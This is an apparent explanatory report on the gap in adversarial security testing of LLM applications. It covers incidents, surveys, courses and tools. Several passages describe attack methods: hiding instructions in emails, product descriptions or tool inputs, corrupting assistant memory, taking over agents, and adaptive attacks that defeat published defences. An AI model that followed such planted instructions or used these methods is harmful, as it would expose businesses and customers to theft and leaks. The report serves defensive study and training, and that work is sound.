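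2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then they moved on to bitcoin and others.

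By November 3, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the investigation is ongoing and that Binance's report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

Most of this attack used methods that predate language models: tampered software, a false identity, malware and stolen credentials. The exception was Binance's own AI tool, as a security expert notes in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

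The published accounts do not establish how the attackers used the tool. They may have given it commands from the engineer's computer, which it ran because he was allowed to use it. That would be an ordinary access-control mistake, the same as in a conventional administration program that lets one employee change a colleague's machine. Or they may have given it text that made it exceed the engineer's permissions, which would be a weakness specific to language models. Even then, the damage depended on the tool having access to the wallet developers' systems.

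If the attackers used the tool as an employee could, a test suite of emails with hidden instructions probably wouldn't have found the problem. A better test assumes that an attacker already controls one engineer's laptop. The tester uses that laptop to ask the AI tool for access to other people's systems and sees what happens. Security teams have long run such tests on ordinary networks, and the only new step is to include the AI tool among the things an intruder might use.

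The same test should extend to the wallets. An intruder with a developer's credentials got the service to authorise billions of dollars in transfers, which suggests that any limits on the size or speed of withdrawals were too weak to stop the theft. Such a limit, like the shop's $100 rule, works no matter who or what makes the request.

The theft is hard to attribute to ignorance. Binance caught the first infection and took sensible steps, and it says it stopped 57 other suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. (The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, which North Korea denies.) The company evidently employed people who understood intrusions. They may not have thought of their own AI tool as part of an intruder's route, or may have known the risk and not yet restricted the tool.

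### When the attacker brings the model

Other recorded AI incidents are not evidence about the people who build LLM applications. OWASP's round-up for early 2026, as summarised by Claw Times, describes eight major incidents between January 1 and April 11. In one, which began in late December 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to explore the systems of Mexican government agencies and develop ways into them.

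The attackers used Claude as their own assistant, so the agencies could have been equally exposed even if they had never bought an AI product. Two kinds of test might have helped, neither of which involves engineers who build support assistants. Penetration tests of the agencies' own systems could have found the weaknesses that the attackers exploited. Anthropic's tests for misuse could have shown how to make Claude refuse more of the work, though that is difficult because a security tester with permission might make the same request.

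Surveys also mix different kinds of events. Cobalt found that 19% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident, but 44% of those incidents came from employees using AI tools without approval, for example by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. The shop could have such a leak even if nobody had ever fooled its support assistant.

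## Why does the gap persist?

Suppose the online shop hires an engineer who has every skill needed to attack its support assistant. If nobody had tested the assistant because nobody knew how, that should change within weeks. But if the release date left no time for testing, or the staff assumed that the model's developer had done it, the new engineer may make little difference. The common explanations for the gap therefore lead to different predictions:

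| Explanation | Do most builders know how to test? | What happens to a skilled engineer's product? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can build on a model without training | No | It gets tested |
| Education lags behind the technology | No | It gets tested |
| Release pressure is strong and penalties are weak | Possibly | It often goes untested |
| Nobody clearly owns the testing | Possibly | It often goes untested |
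| Models and attacks change too fast | Their knowledge dates quickly | Its tests go out of date |
| Prompt injection has no complete fix | Possibly | It gets tested and stays vulnerable |

### More people can build on a model

A few years ago, a company that wanted software to sort its email usually had to train a model, which required someone who understood machine learning. Now a programmer can send each email to a rented model with a few lines of code, and the code works even if the programmer has never heard of prompt injection.

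Vanta, which sells compliance software, reports in *The “builder” boom breaking security* that builder roles grew 311% in a year among its more than 16,000 customers. Vanta uses "builder" for anyone expected to make software or automations, including staff in sales and legal departments. The number of "GTM engineers", who do technical work for sales and marketing teams, rose 1,329%. Vanta gives no starting numbers, and a rise from 10 people to 143 would produce about the same percentage. The figures also come from job titles, so a marketer with a new title counts as a new builder even if the work hasn't changed.

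Vanta also reports hundreds of "AI security" alerts a month, up from none a year earlier, but the alert category is new. About half of the alerts concern machines running suspicious or untrusted models, which is a different problem from an assistant following instructions in a stranger's email.

Code made by people outside engineering may also not go through the checks that catch engineers' mistakes. Zeltser notes that employees who aren't developers often generate code with AI outside the pipeline where a company runs its code security tools. If someone in the shop's marketing department builds an assistant that answers product questions, it could reach customers without any of the tests required for the engineers' code.

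The share of builders with no security training has probably grown, though none of these studies measured what builders know. Low barriers to entry can't explain the whole gap, because expert teams, such as the Microsoft team behind RD-Agent, also leave out tests.

### Education lags behind

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so no computer science degree finished before then covered it under that name. David C writes that even experienced web developers don't understand it well, and that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover it.

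Many programmers had little security training even before language models became popular. *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) summarises a survey of 962 programmers that closed in January 2022. Just over 60% said nobody had ever offered them training in software security or privacy. About 65% said they had a lot or a great deal of interest in developing secure software, but only 22% said they knew that much about how to do it.

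Ryan and colleagues recruited respondents mainly by asking popular programming experts to post about the survey. They stressed that respondents needed no interest in security, but people who volunteer for a long security survey probably have more interest than most. That makes the low knowledge figure more striking, though it is self-reported. The figure also concerns ordinary software, so it can't show how many builders understand prompt injection.

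### What happens when someone asks for security

Ryan and colleagues cite experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which students, freelancers and professional developers wrote code to store users' passwords. The researchers explicitly asked some participants to make the code secure. Asking raised the odds of a secure solution by up to 30 times and had a much larger effect than the software library they used.

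Odds are not probabilities, so if 5% of developers stored passwords securely without a reminder, odds 30 times as high would mean about 61% did with one. That is still a large change. One sentence of instructions can't have taught anyone cryptography, so many of the developers must have already known a secure method or been able to look one up.

The shop's manager might likewise say "have the assistant paying refunds by Friday", or add "and make sure nobody can use it to steal". A competent engineer given the second instruction would probably put the $100 limit in the refund function. But while a developer can find a standard solution for secure password storage in minutes, an engineer who searches for a way to stop prompt injection may find a filter with impressive test results and install that instead of the limit.

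Ryan and colleagues' survey also lets them compare the effects of knowledge and workplace. They asked which of 12 common security practices each respondent's workplace used, including basic adversarial tests that require no particular attacking skill. About half of the respondents reported five or fewer. The researchers then looked at how closely the number of practices went with other answers from people employed in organisations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

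| Respondent's answers about | Correlation with number of practices |
|---|---|
| Time, support and priority given to security at work | 0.63 |
| Own knowledge of software security | 0.31 |
| Freedom to introduce security tools and raise concerns | 0.25 |
| Interest in developing secure software | 0.20 |

The workplace matters about twice as much as knowledge by this measure, but the comparison is biased towards the workplace. One developer's knowledge can hardly determine what a whole company does, whereas the questions about priorities and practices both describe the company. The same person also answered both sets of questions, so someone fed up with an employer may have rated it poorly on both. Knowledge and practices can also affect each other, since a company that sends penetration-test results to its developers probably teaches them something.

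Even people at workplaces that score well can lack time for security. Among respondents whose workplaces used all 12 practices, 91% said their team gave security high priority, but 59% spent no more than about two hours a week on it. Some may not have counted security work that was built into their daily tasks.

### Deadlines and weak penalties

In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. According to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), 58% said security review can't keep up with how fast they ship code. ActiveState, which co-sponsored the survey, sells vetted open-source packages, and its chief executive wrote the summary.

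The same respondents seem aware of the threats. Among the security experts, 90% were concerned about prompt injection, compared with 11% in O'Reilly's survey. This difference probably comes more from how the surveys asked than from who answered. The Linux Foundation asked about each threat on a list, so respondents could easily express concern about all of them, while O'Reilly's figures look like people's main worries.

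The most common reason for delaying a security fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). In both cases, the team knows about the flaw and has a fix available. Fear of breaking something may result from weak tests, because a team with a good test suite can quickly check whether an update broke anything.

Skilled engineers may also decide that thorough testing isn't worth the money. Suppose the testing would take one of the shop's engineers a month and cost $15,000. If forbidden refunds cost the shop $300 a month, the testing would take more than four years to pay for itself, even if it prevented all of them. A leaked home address may cost the shop nothing, because the customer suffers the harm and may never learn where the address came from. The airline whose chatbot misstated its bereavement policy had to pay $812.02, which is less than many engineers earn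 in a week. These sums can excuse skipping expensive tests, but not leaving out a refund cap, which takes an afternoon to add.

There is little direct evidence about penalties. The closest comes from a survey by Ryan and colleagues that included programmers whose code had been breached. More than half of them said that security practices improved in the long term, about a quarter saw no improvement, and the rest said that the improvements lasted only a few months. Few things show a team the danger more clearly than a breach, so ignorance can't be the main reason that some teams went back to their old habits.

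### What security staff think of developers

Developers' attitudes are behind much of the gap, according to *The AI Security Blind Spot*, a survey by Harness, a software company that sells security tools. Harness commissioned the research firm Sapio to question 500 people responsible for securing AI applications in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and 74% said developers see security as a blocker to AI innovation.

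The survey didn't include the developers' own views. Most of the programmers whom Ryan and colleagues questioned several years earlier said they wanted to write secure code, though they were a different group. Both results could be accurate, because a developer who cares about security may still resent a review that delays a release by three weeks and ends with a demand to stop all prompt injection, which nobody can do.

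In Harness' survey, 62% of respondents said developers lack the time to understand the security of AI applications, and 62% said they lack the training. At least 24% of respondents must have given both answers, and as many as 62% may have. The survey doesn't establish whether developers with more time would learn what the training would teach them.

The 74% for developers' attitudes is less remarkable than it looks alone, because people tend to agree with statements that a survey puts in front of them. Agreement with most of Harness' statements about AI risk fell between 62% and 75%. This included some colourfully worded statements, with 75% agreeing that threats to AI applications were "a whole new kettle of fish" and 72% that unapproved AI use was "a gaping chasm" in their security.

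Harness also reports that 76% of organisations had experienced a prompt injection incident, while Cobalt found that only 19% had experienced an AI security incident of any kind. Harness describes its incidents as cases in which attackers targeted an application, so its figure may include failed attacks.

About 34% of developers say they tell the security team before they start on an AI application, 53% say they do so later but before release, and 14% only after release or an incident. So most developers tell the security team before release, but many do it late. At the design stage, the shop could easily decide that an assistant reading strangers' emails shouldn't control payments, but making that change a week before launch would mean rebuilding the product.

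### Whose job is it?

Even people who know what needs testing may assume someone else is doing it. In Zeltser's survey, the head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

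Respondents without settled accountability were about twice as likely as those with an accountable security chief to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. The group without settled accountability was small, however, and companies new to AI may not have had time to assign an owner or set up controls. The Linux Foundation's survey has a similar result for software in general. Only 30% of teams had a dedicated role or group for AI threats, and 43% of those teams fixed most new security alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Larger budgets could account for some of that difference.

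Zeltser's respondents also worried most about some of the things they protected least. Dedicated controls were rarest for the software that connects a model to its tools, the text flowing through an agent, and the credentials the agent uses. Respondents most often named the text and the credentials as their greatest worries, so they were almost certainly aware of the danger. Their general security tools may cover part of it, but those who worry evidently don't think that is enough.

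Hiring suggests that companies put more effort into building AI than into governing it. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) cites an Axipro study of European hiring, which found seven openings for AI builders for every one in AI governance. But the ratio is weak evidence of whether companies test their products, because one reviewer can check the work of several builders and governance staff often write policies rather than attack products.

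Some risks also go untested because one company builds the product and another provides the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI tools that screen job applicants, considers retraining the model the best-supported way to keep instructions separate from data. Engineers at an online shop that rents a hosted model can't retrain it, so they are partly right to regard prompt injection as the provider's problem. But if each side tests only what it can fix, the provider makes the model more resistant to injection, the shop checks its refund function, and nobody checks what the model can do with a seller's product description and a customer's address when an injection succeeds.

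### Tests that go out of date

An ordinary test can remain useful for years. A $5,000 refund request will test the shop's limit as well next year as it does today. A list of malicious emails becomes outdated much sooner, because model developers train new versions to resist attacks that worked on old ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The shop's tester would learn very little from attacks copied from those tests.

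Gray Swan, the company that also tested Opus 5, runs a public competition to keep its attacks current. Participants hide instructions in emails, web pages or code and try to make an agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. The researchers pass successful attacks to the companies whose models failed, so those attacks should become less useful against the next versions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, a pace that a small company can't match.

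Upgrading the model doesn't remove the need to test, either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models. Switching to a more capable model could therefore make a product easier to abuse.

The outside packages in a product change too. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 60% of organisations and projects said that AI coding tools had increased the number of these packages in their code. Among practitioners, 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance from frequent updates, and only 44% felt prepared for it.

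Rapid change doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. If it were, repositories should be full of old adversarial tests that nobody maintains, but Dai and colleagues found adversarial tests in only eight of 157 popular agent projects. Most teams seem never to have written any, unless they deleted them or kept them private. Some may have decided that a test that would soon be out of date wasn't worth writing. But that wouldn't explain why many of the projects also had no ordinary security tests, such as the $5,000 request.

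### Does skill matter if nobody can fix prompt injection?

Many specialists think that no team can secure its product, at least against prompt injection, whereas all of these explanations suggest that a knowledgeable team with enough time could. David C and OpenAI are among these specialists. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The proof by Pant and colleagues supports their view for models of the standard kind.

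Published defences have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defences they tested, using automated methods and a contest with over 500 human participants. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adapted attacks got past all eight defences more than half the time. Specialists invented these defences, and most had reported good results. If they couldn't tell that their own defences were weak, an ordinary builder with good training might not have done better.

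Even the companies with the most expertise build models that can be attacked successfully. Participants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against all 13 models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

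Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A determined expert could therefore succeed more often than the average, even with less information.

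Newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on the company's test of indirect prompt injection in October 2026, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Even if the score is accurate, a failure rate of about 3% would be too high for an assistant that could pay out unlimited refunds.

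Better separation of instructions from data might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an attacker can also corrupt the information an agent acts on. If a customer falsely writes that a kettle cost $90, an AI assistant may refund $90 without following any hidden instruction. Catching this would require checking the price against the order.

This evidence greatly weakens one argument that engineers lack skill, which is that penetration testers find prompt injection in many products. They would find it in products made by excellent engineers too, so the flaw by itself is almost no evidence of what the builder knows.

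*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine sets of defences, adjusting its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works best when the builder knows exactly what to look for, for example a particular password, and would have more trouble recognising a misleading promise to a customer.

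An engineer therefore has to know enough to choose the defence that works, even though nobody knows how to make the model itself safe. David C's first recommendation is to make sure developers know about prompt injection. He also advises against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. An engineer has to understand the problem to give that advice, and needs a manager willing to act on it by cancelling or shrinking a product.

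The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection also leaves much of the gap unexplained. By an estimate from Cobalt's 2026 figures, about 60% of serious findings in LLM applications were something other than prompt injection. The lack of a fix also doesn't explain why a team wouldn't test its refund limit, since that test takes no understanding of models and a faulty limit has a fix that works every time.

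### How long SQL injection lasted

SQL injection spread for more than a decade, even though programmers had a complete fix for most of that time. Java's standard database library, for example, has included the fix, parameterised queries, since 1997. David C writes that by the peak around 2010, databases had become a core part of many websites, and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Cobalt was still finding SQL injection in LLM applications in 2025.

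A fix that experts know about can take many years to reach ordinary products. The history doesn't show whether individual programmers were ignorant or in a hurry. Someone who pasted a visitor's name into a database query in 2005 may never have heard of SQL injection, or may have planned to fix the code after launch, and better defaults helped in both cases.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* finds the same pattern in cross-site scripting, where an attacker puts malicious code into a web page that other people view. Developers contained it by changing how pages handle outside text and by restricting where code may come from. Trying to recognise every malicious input had worked poorly for both flaws.

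Nobody can yet build an equivalent of the parameterised query into the libraries that send text to models. Pant and colleagues therefore compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which data spills past its allotted space in memory and can take control of a program. Containing buffer overflows took decades of partial defences and, eventually, programming languages that manage memory safely. If prompt injection follows the same course, builders will have to understand it for much longer than if a safe default could protect their products.

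The break-ins that led to better defaults for SQL were hard to ignore because stolen customer databases often turn up for sale. Pressure for better defaults may build more slowly with prompt injection, since victims may never notice a successful attack.

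## Does training close the gap?

If builders leave AI products untested because they don't know how to test them, training should help. There are many courses for sale, but the longest ones on attacking AI systems are for people who already work in security. Courses for builders tend to focus on evaluation and spend less time on attacks.

### Courses for security specialists

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, runs a three-day course on attacking AI systems, *SEC536*, by Nethercott and Douglas. Learners spend much of it in 15 labs, where they identify which model a practice product uses, plant instructions in documents and emails it will read, corrupt an assistant's memory, and take over agents through the tools connected to them. After each attack, the instructors explain which design decision or control would have stopped it. An engineer who finishes the course should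 know how to hide instructions in a product description on the online shop's site, and why a limit in the refund function would contain the damage.

*SEC545*, by AbuGharbia, is a five-day SANS course on defence. Learners build and attack AI infrastructure for four days, then spend part of the fifth in a contest to find and fix its weaknesses. It also includes a threat-modelling exercise. Much of the syllabus covers training and hosting models, which the shop doesn't do because it rents its model.

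The security training company OffSec sells a longer course, *AI-300*, which takes 50 to 100 hours. It ends with a 24-hour exam in which the candidate has to break into a simulated company that uses AI. The syllabus (OffSec, 2026) has 11 modules, including one on threat modelling and others on attacking agents and the documents they retrieve. Ensign InfoSecurity's *OffSec Authorised Training Partner* page lists cybersecurity fundamentals and basic familiarity with language models as prerequisites.

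| | SEC536 | SEC545 | AI-300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Attack | Defence | Attack |
| Length | 3 days | 5 days | 50–100 hours |
| Practical work | 15 labs | 20 labs and a contest | Labs and a 24-hour exam |
| Should already know | Web programming interfaces, general web security | Linux, Git, containers, Amazon's cloud | Cybersecurity fundamentals, basics of language models |
| Main audience | Penetration testers and other security staff | Security engineers | Experienced security professionals |

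AI-300 starts at $1,749. SANS charged $7,650 for a five-day introductory security course at its spring 2026 event in Orlando, plus $999 for an exam, so SEC545 probably costs several thousand dollars too. The engineer's time could cost the shop more than AI-300 itself. If a month of an engineer's work costs $15,000, the 50 to 100 hours for AI-300 would cost roughly $5,000 to $9,000.

A builder could follow SEC536, since it requires only a general knowledge of web security and no background in AI. But Nethercott and Douglas recommend taking two other SANS courses first, one on hacking techniques and one on penetration testing. Few employers would pay for those for an engineer whose job is to build a support assistant. Their list of intended learners includes data scientists and technical managers but not ordinary software developers.

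The shop may not need to train everyone, though. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, analysed answers from 863 programmers in organisations and found that they take security concerns first to their managers and teams. One trained engineer could therefore help several colleagues, but not those who don't realise they have something to ask about, such as an engineer who thinks a mail filter has solved prompt injection.

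### Certificates and a moving syllabus

Several courses lead to certificates. GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, has a hands-on exam for SEC536. Candidates attack working systems instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Until February 9, 2027, people can buy the exam only with a course. EC-Council, another certification body, also has an offensive AI certificate. Fast Lane's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* page lists the online course at $2,199.

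A practical exam is better evidence of skill than a survey answer because the candidate has to make an attack work, but it is less clear how long that evidence stays good. In May 2026, Nethercott and Douglas offered SEC536 as a two-day course with 10 labs. By November it had a third day and five more labs, on subjects such as corrupting an assistant's memory and planting malicious code in a chat page. Someone who took the May version may never have practised either attack.

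Certifiers disagree about how quickly such skills go out of date. GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs* says that its AI defence certificate will be valid for four years from July 2026 for people who passed the trial exam. The certificate from Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass* lasts one year. One year seems more sensible for knowledge of how attacks are worded, but knowing how to trace a delivery note to a payment should stay useful for much longer than four years.

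### Courses for builders

Builders who want to learn evaluation can choose from several courses. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs*, and say they have refined the material with more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. The course runs for four weeks, according to Maven's *Cohort-based courses* listing. In a free series of 17 emails, Husain and Shankar argue that a general measure such as "helpfulness" is too vague and that published model benchmarks don't reflect a particular application's failures. A shop whose assistant handles refunds, for example, would do better to score whether it refunded the right amount.

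Evidently AI offers a free three-week course, *LLM evaluation for AI builders*, with 10 coding tutorials on subjects that include designing an LLM judge, checking the judge's quality, and adversarial testing. Since material like this is free, the price of courses can't explain why a builder has never learned to evaluate a product, though lack of time could.

The training company NobleProg offers a course closer to what the shop's engineers need. It covers application security for people who build with language models, and its intended learners include backend engineers and technical leads. They need to know Python and the basics of logins and web interfaces, but not machine learning. In one module, learners practice scoring an application's security on the course's final project.

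Universities could train builders before their first job, but they have been slow to teach even ordinary secure coding. *Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) cites research showing that highly regarded universities teach surprisingly little of it and that lecturers routinely use insecure functions in their example code. Many teachers would like to change their material but lack the time. Some universities now have students build and test LLM applications. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues analysed the 99 student reports from one such course. The students mostly had to check whether their applications worked, which is useful practice but doesn't cover attacks.

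### Attack games

In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text, called flags, that prove they succeeded. SANS runs several similar contests. Its annual SANS Holiday Hack Challenge is free and open to players of every level, and AI is one of its six skill areas in 2026. In Core NetWars, players search a fictional media company for compromised systems and vulnerable AI models. Some paid courses use the same format. Singh's two-day course *AI SecureOps* was offered in Singapore in April 2026 for 2,600 Singapore dollars.

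Unlike lectures, games let players practice changing an attack after it fails. Participants in Gray Swan's competition averaged almost 600 attempts each. Few engineers would make that many on their own product before a release.

A flag also makes scoring easy, because the player either has it or doesn't. At the shop, the tester first has to decide what would count as a successful attack and where to look for it, such as in the payment records. The maker of a game puts in a weakness for players to find, but when a tester attacks the real assistant for a week and finds nothing, the shop has to work out, without a flag, whether the assistant is sound or the tester missed something.

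### What the syllabuses leave out

The published syllabuses cover the skills that a tester of AI products needs very unevenly:

| Skill | SEC536 | SEC545 | AI-300 | Evaluation courses for builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Mapping where untrusted text can enter | A full exercise | One module | Not listed |
| Writing attacks | Most labs | Several labs | Most modules | One unit in Evidently AI's course |
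| Repeated trials | Published success rates of jailbreaks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Scoring replies with a judge | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Central |
| Retesting after a model change | Not listed | Scanning model files for malicious code | Not listed | Using scores to decide on upgrades |

Syllabuses are summaries, so an instructor may well have learners repeat an attack 100 times even if the syllabus doesn't mention it. EC-Council's outline, for example, has a module on testing and evaluation that could cover almost anything. But GIAC's seven published exam objectives all concern understanding systems and attacks, and none mentions measuring how often an attack succeeds.

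SEC536 only partly covers repeated trials. Nethercott and Douglas give the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique, so learners at least find out that attacks work some of the time. But those rates were measured on other products, so the shop can't use them to decide how many clean runs would justify giving its own assistant control of refunds.

Retesting gets little attention outside the evaluation courses. The scanning taught in SEC545 can detect malicious code hidden in a downloaded model file, but it wouldn't detect that a provider's update had made the assistant more likely to accept a fake note from the returns department. Maven's *AI Evals Certification Course for Engineers & Product Managers* promises to teach the use of evaluation results in deciding on releases and model upgrades. Engineers could also test security this way by adding malicious emails to those evaluations.

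These omissions are less serious than they look. The statistics are quick to learn compared with writing good attacks, so it makes sense for security courses to spend most of their hours on attacks. The company would have to combine the two kinds of course itself, or send a security tester and a builder to the courses and have them work together afterwards.

### What training developers receive

Few developers have taken anything like these courses. The most detailed figures come from Ryan and colleagues' survey of 962 programmers, which closed before the term "prompt injection" existed and so covers only ordinary secure coding. In the survey, 60% reported no offer of training, but that figure combines the 51.5% of respondents who answered no with the roughly 9% who said the question didn't apply to them.

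Ryan and colleagues asked the 381 people who said yes to describe their training. Only 220 of them, or 23% of the whole sample, described training in secure coding. Another 40 described general security advice, such as how to avoid phishing, 27 described only privacy training, and 75 left the answer blank.

The quality of the training varied widely. It sounded very relevant to the developer's work in 91 of the 220 descriptions, and very interactive in 24. One respondent only had to read a document and sign it. At least five people didn't or couldn't attend, including one who "ended up not going to it due to project pressures".

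In their later summary, Ryan and colleagues found only 36 respondents, under 4% of the sample, whose training was both very relevant and at least monthly. The real number is probably higher, because most people wrote a sentence or less and didn't mention how often they trained, but even twice as many would be under 8%. Companies may have added training on language models since 2022. If they did so in the same way, a typical builder will have been told not to paste secrets into a chatbot, which wouldn't help anyone test a support assistant.

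### Does secure-coding training work?

Ryan and colleagues searched the literature and found no study designed mainly to measure whether training makes developers' code more secure. Several studies touched on the question while investigating something else, but their results are unclear. In one laboratory study, Oliveira and colleagues wrote that security classes and secure code were "highly correlated", but their table gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that people who had taken classes did slightly worse.

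The most influential evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a competition in which teams wrote software and then attacked each other's programs. The organisers reported in 2016 that contestants who had taken a related online course appeared to do considerably better, with a p-value of 0.086. If the course had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

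Two later papers on the same competition reported no statistically significant effect, and one concluded that training probably has a small impact at most. In a subsequent literature review, researchers asked why education was "not working". Ryan and colleagues object that a result just short of the threshold for significance is weak evidence for an effect rather than evidence against one. Contestants who skipped the online course may also have had training elsewhere, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Ryan and colleagues are right that the competition can't show that training failed, though it can't show that training worked either.

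Other studies measured attitudes or habits instead of code. After an internal capture-the-flag contest at the file-storage company Dropbox, developers seemed less overconfident, knew about a wider range of weaknesses and felt more comfortable with the security team. Lower confidence could help with prompt injection, because an engineer who trusts a filter too much is likely to give the assistant too much power.

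Follow-up after the course also seems to matter. Poller and colleagues followed a team through one round of security consulting and training, and the team's enthusiasm faded because nothing in the organisation sustained it. Tuladhar and colleagues observed a company where developers also struggled at first to apply their formal training, but their practice improved through daily discussions of security, which management supported. These are observations of individual companies, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

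### Twelve developers, before and after a course

*A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of training more directly. Twelve developers, half of them with five years' experience or less, each wrote two sets of user-account features for a web application, such as logins, password resets and administrator roles. All used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help write the code.

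For the first set, the developers prompted the model however they liked. They then took a course that taught them to work out where in the software each protection belongs and to write prompts that state the security requirements, including who may do what and which inputs the program should reject. They then wrote the second set, starting again from an empty project. Half of the developers did the two sets in the opposite order, in case one was harder.

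Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 submissions by hand and scored each weakness they confirmed, giving four points for critical severity, three for high, two for medium and one for low.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Critical weaknesses | 24 | 5 |
| High | 80 | 54 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 |
| Low | 20 | 19 |
| All weaknesses | 162 | 111 |
| Total points | 432 | 267 |

Nine developers improved, two had the same score as before, and one got worse. This is unlikely to be luck. If nothing had really changed between the two rounds, each of the ten scores that moved would have been as likely to rise as to fall, which gives 1,024 equally likely patterns. When the size of the changes is taken into account, only six of those patterns are as lopsided as the real one, a probability of about 0.6%.

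The developers almost certainly did better the second time, but the training may not be the whole reason. They had just spent a session building similar features with the same model, and people often do better on a second attempt anyway. Switching the order of the two sets doesn't rule out this practice effect, because everyone took the course between their first and second attempts. Kharma and colleagues argue that the improvement is too large and consistent for practice to explain fully. Its size gives their argument some support, but its consistency adds little, because practice would also help nearly everyone.

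The course also reminded the developers that security mattered. In the password experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, just asking for secure code had a very large effect. Some of the 12 developers may have already known that a program should check who made the request before it deletes an account, but only put this in their prompts after the course brought it up. Finding out whether the course taught them or only reminded them would take a control group that did both rounds with a one-line request for secure code and no course. Kharma and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't prove cause and effect, and that their own role as reviewers may have biased the scores.

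Even if the course caused all the improvement, the applications still weren't secure. After training, the average submission had more than nine weaknesses, four or five of them rated high. Missing or faulty checks on what each user may see and do fell by about half, from 30 to 14. Weaknesses in session handling didn't change, and weaknesses in availability and resistance to abuse rose from 13 to 15. Kharma and colleagues suggest that developers can easily ask a model for a permission check, whereas other protections depend more on the framework's default settings and on deeper expertise.

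### Writing code with a model and securing one

The 12 developers used a language model to write an application that had no language model in it. Once the model had written a correct permission check, the check ran as ordinary code and worked the same way every time. The shop's assistant, by contrast, runs a model in the finished product, where it reads text from strangers and may respond differently each time. The experiment did not require anyone to attack a model, repeat a test or judge a reply.

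Some of the training would still help the shop. An engineer who has learned to state permission rules might make the refund function check that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is within the limit, whatever the assistant requests. But the same engineer might never think to test a product description, because a course on user accounts gives no reason to suspect one.

Researchers could test whether training helps builders with that by randomly assigning 84 of them to two equal groups. One group would take a course, and the other would get a short note saying that attackers may try to misuse the assistant. Both would then test a copy of the shop's assistant with instructions hidden in a product description. If the course raised the share of builders who find the instructions from 30% to 60%, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.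 Six months later, both groups could test a second assistant, with a newer model and a different weakness, to show whether the skill lasts.

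## Can testing tools make up for missing expertise?

An online shop that can't spare an engineer for a course can still download a testing tool, often for free. The makers of one such tool, NVIDIA's *garak*, say on its website that they want to "lift the LLM security poverty line". These tools can supply hundreds of attacks to an engineer who couldn't write them. But the engineer still has to connect the tool to the right part of the product, specify what the product must never do and interpret the results.

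### What each kind of tool does

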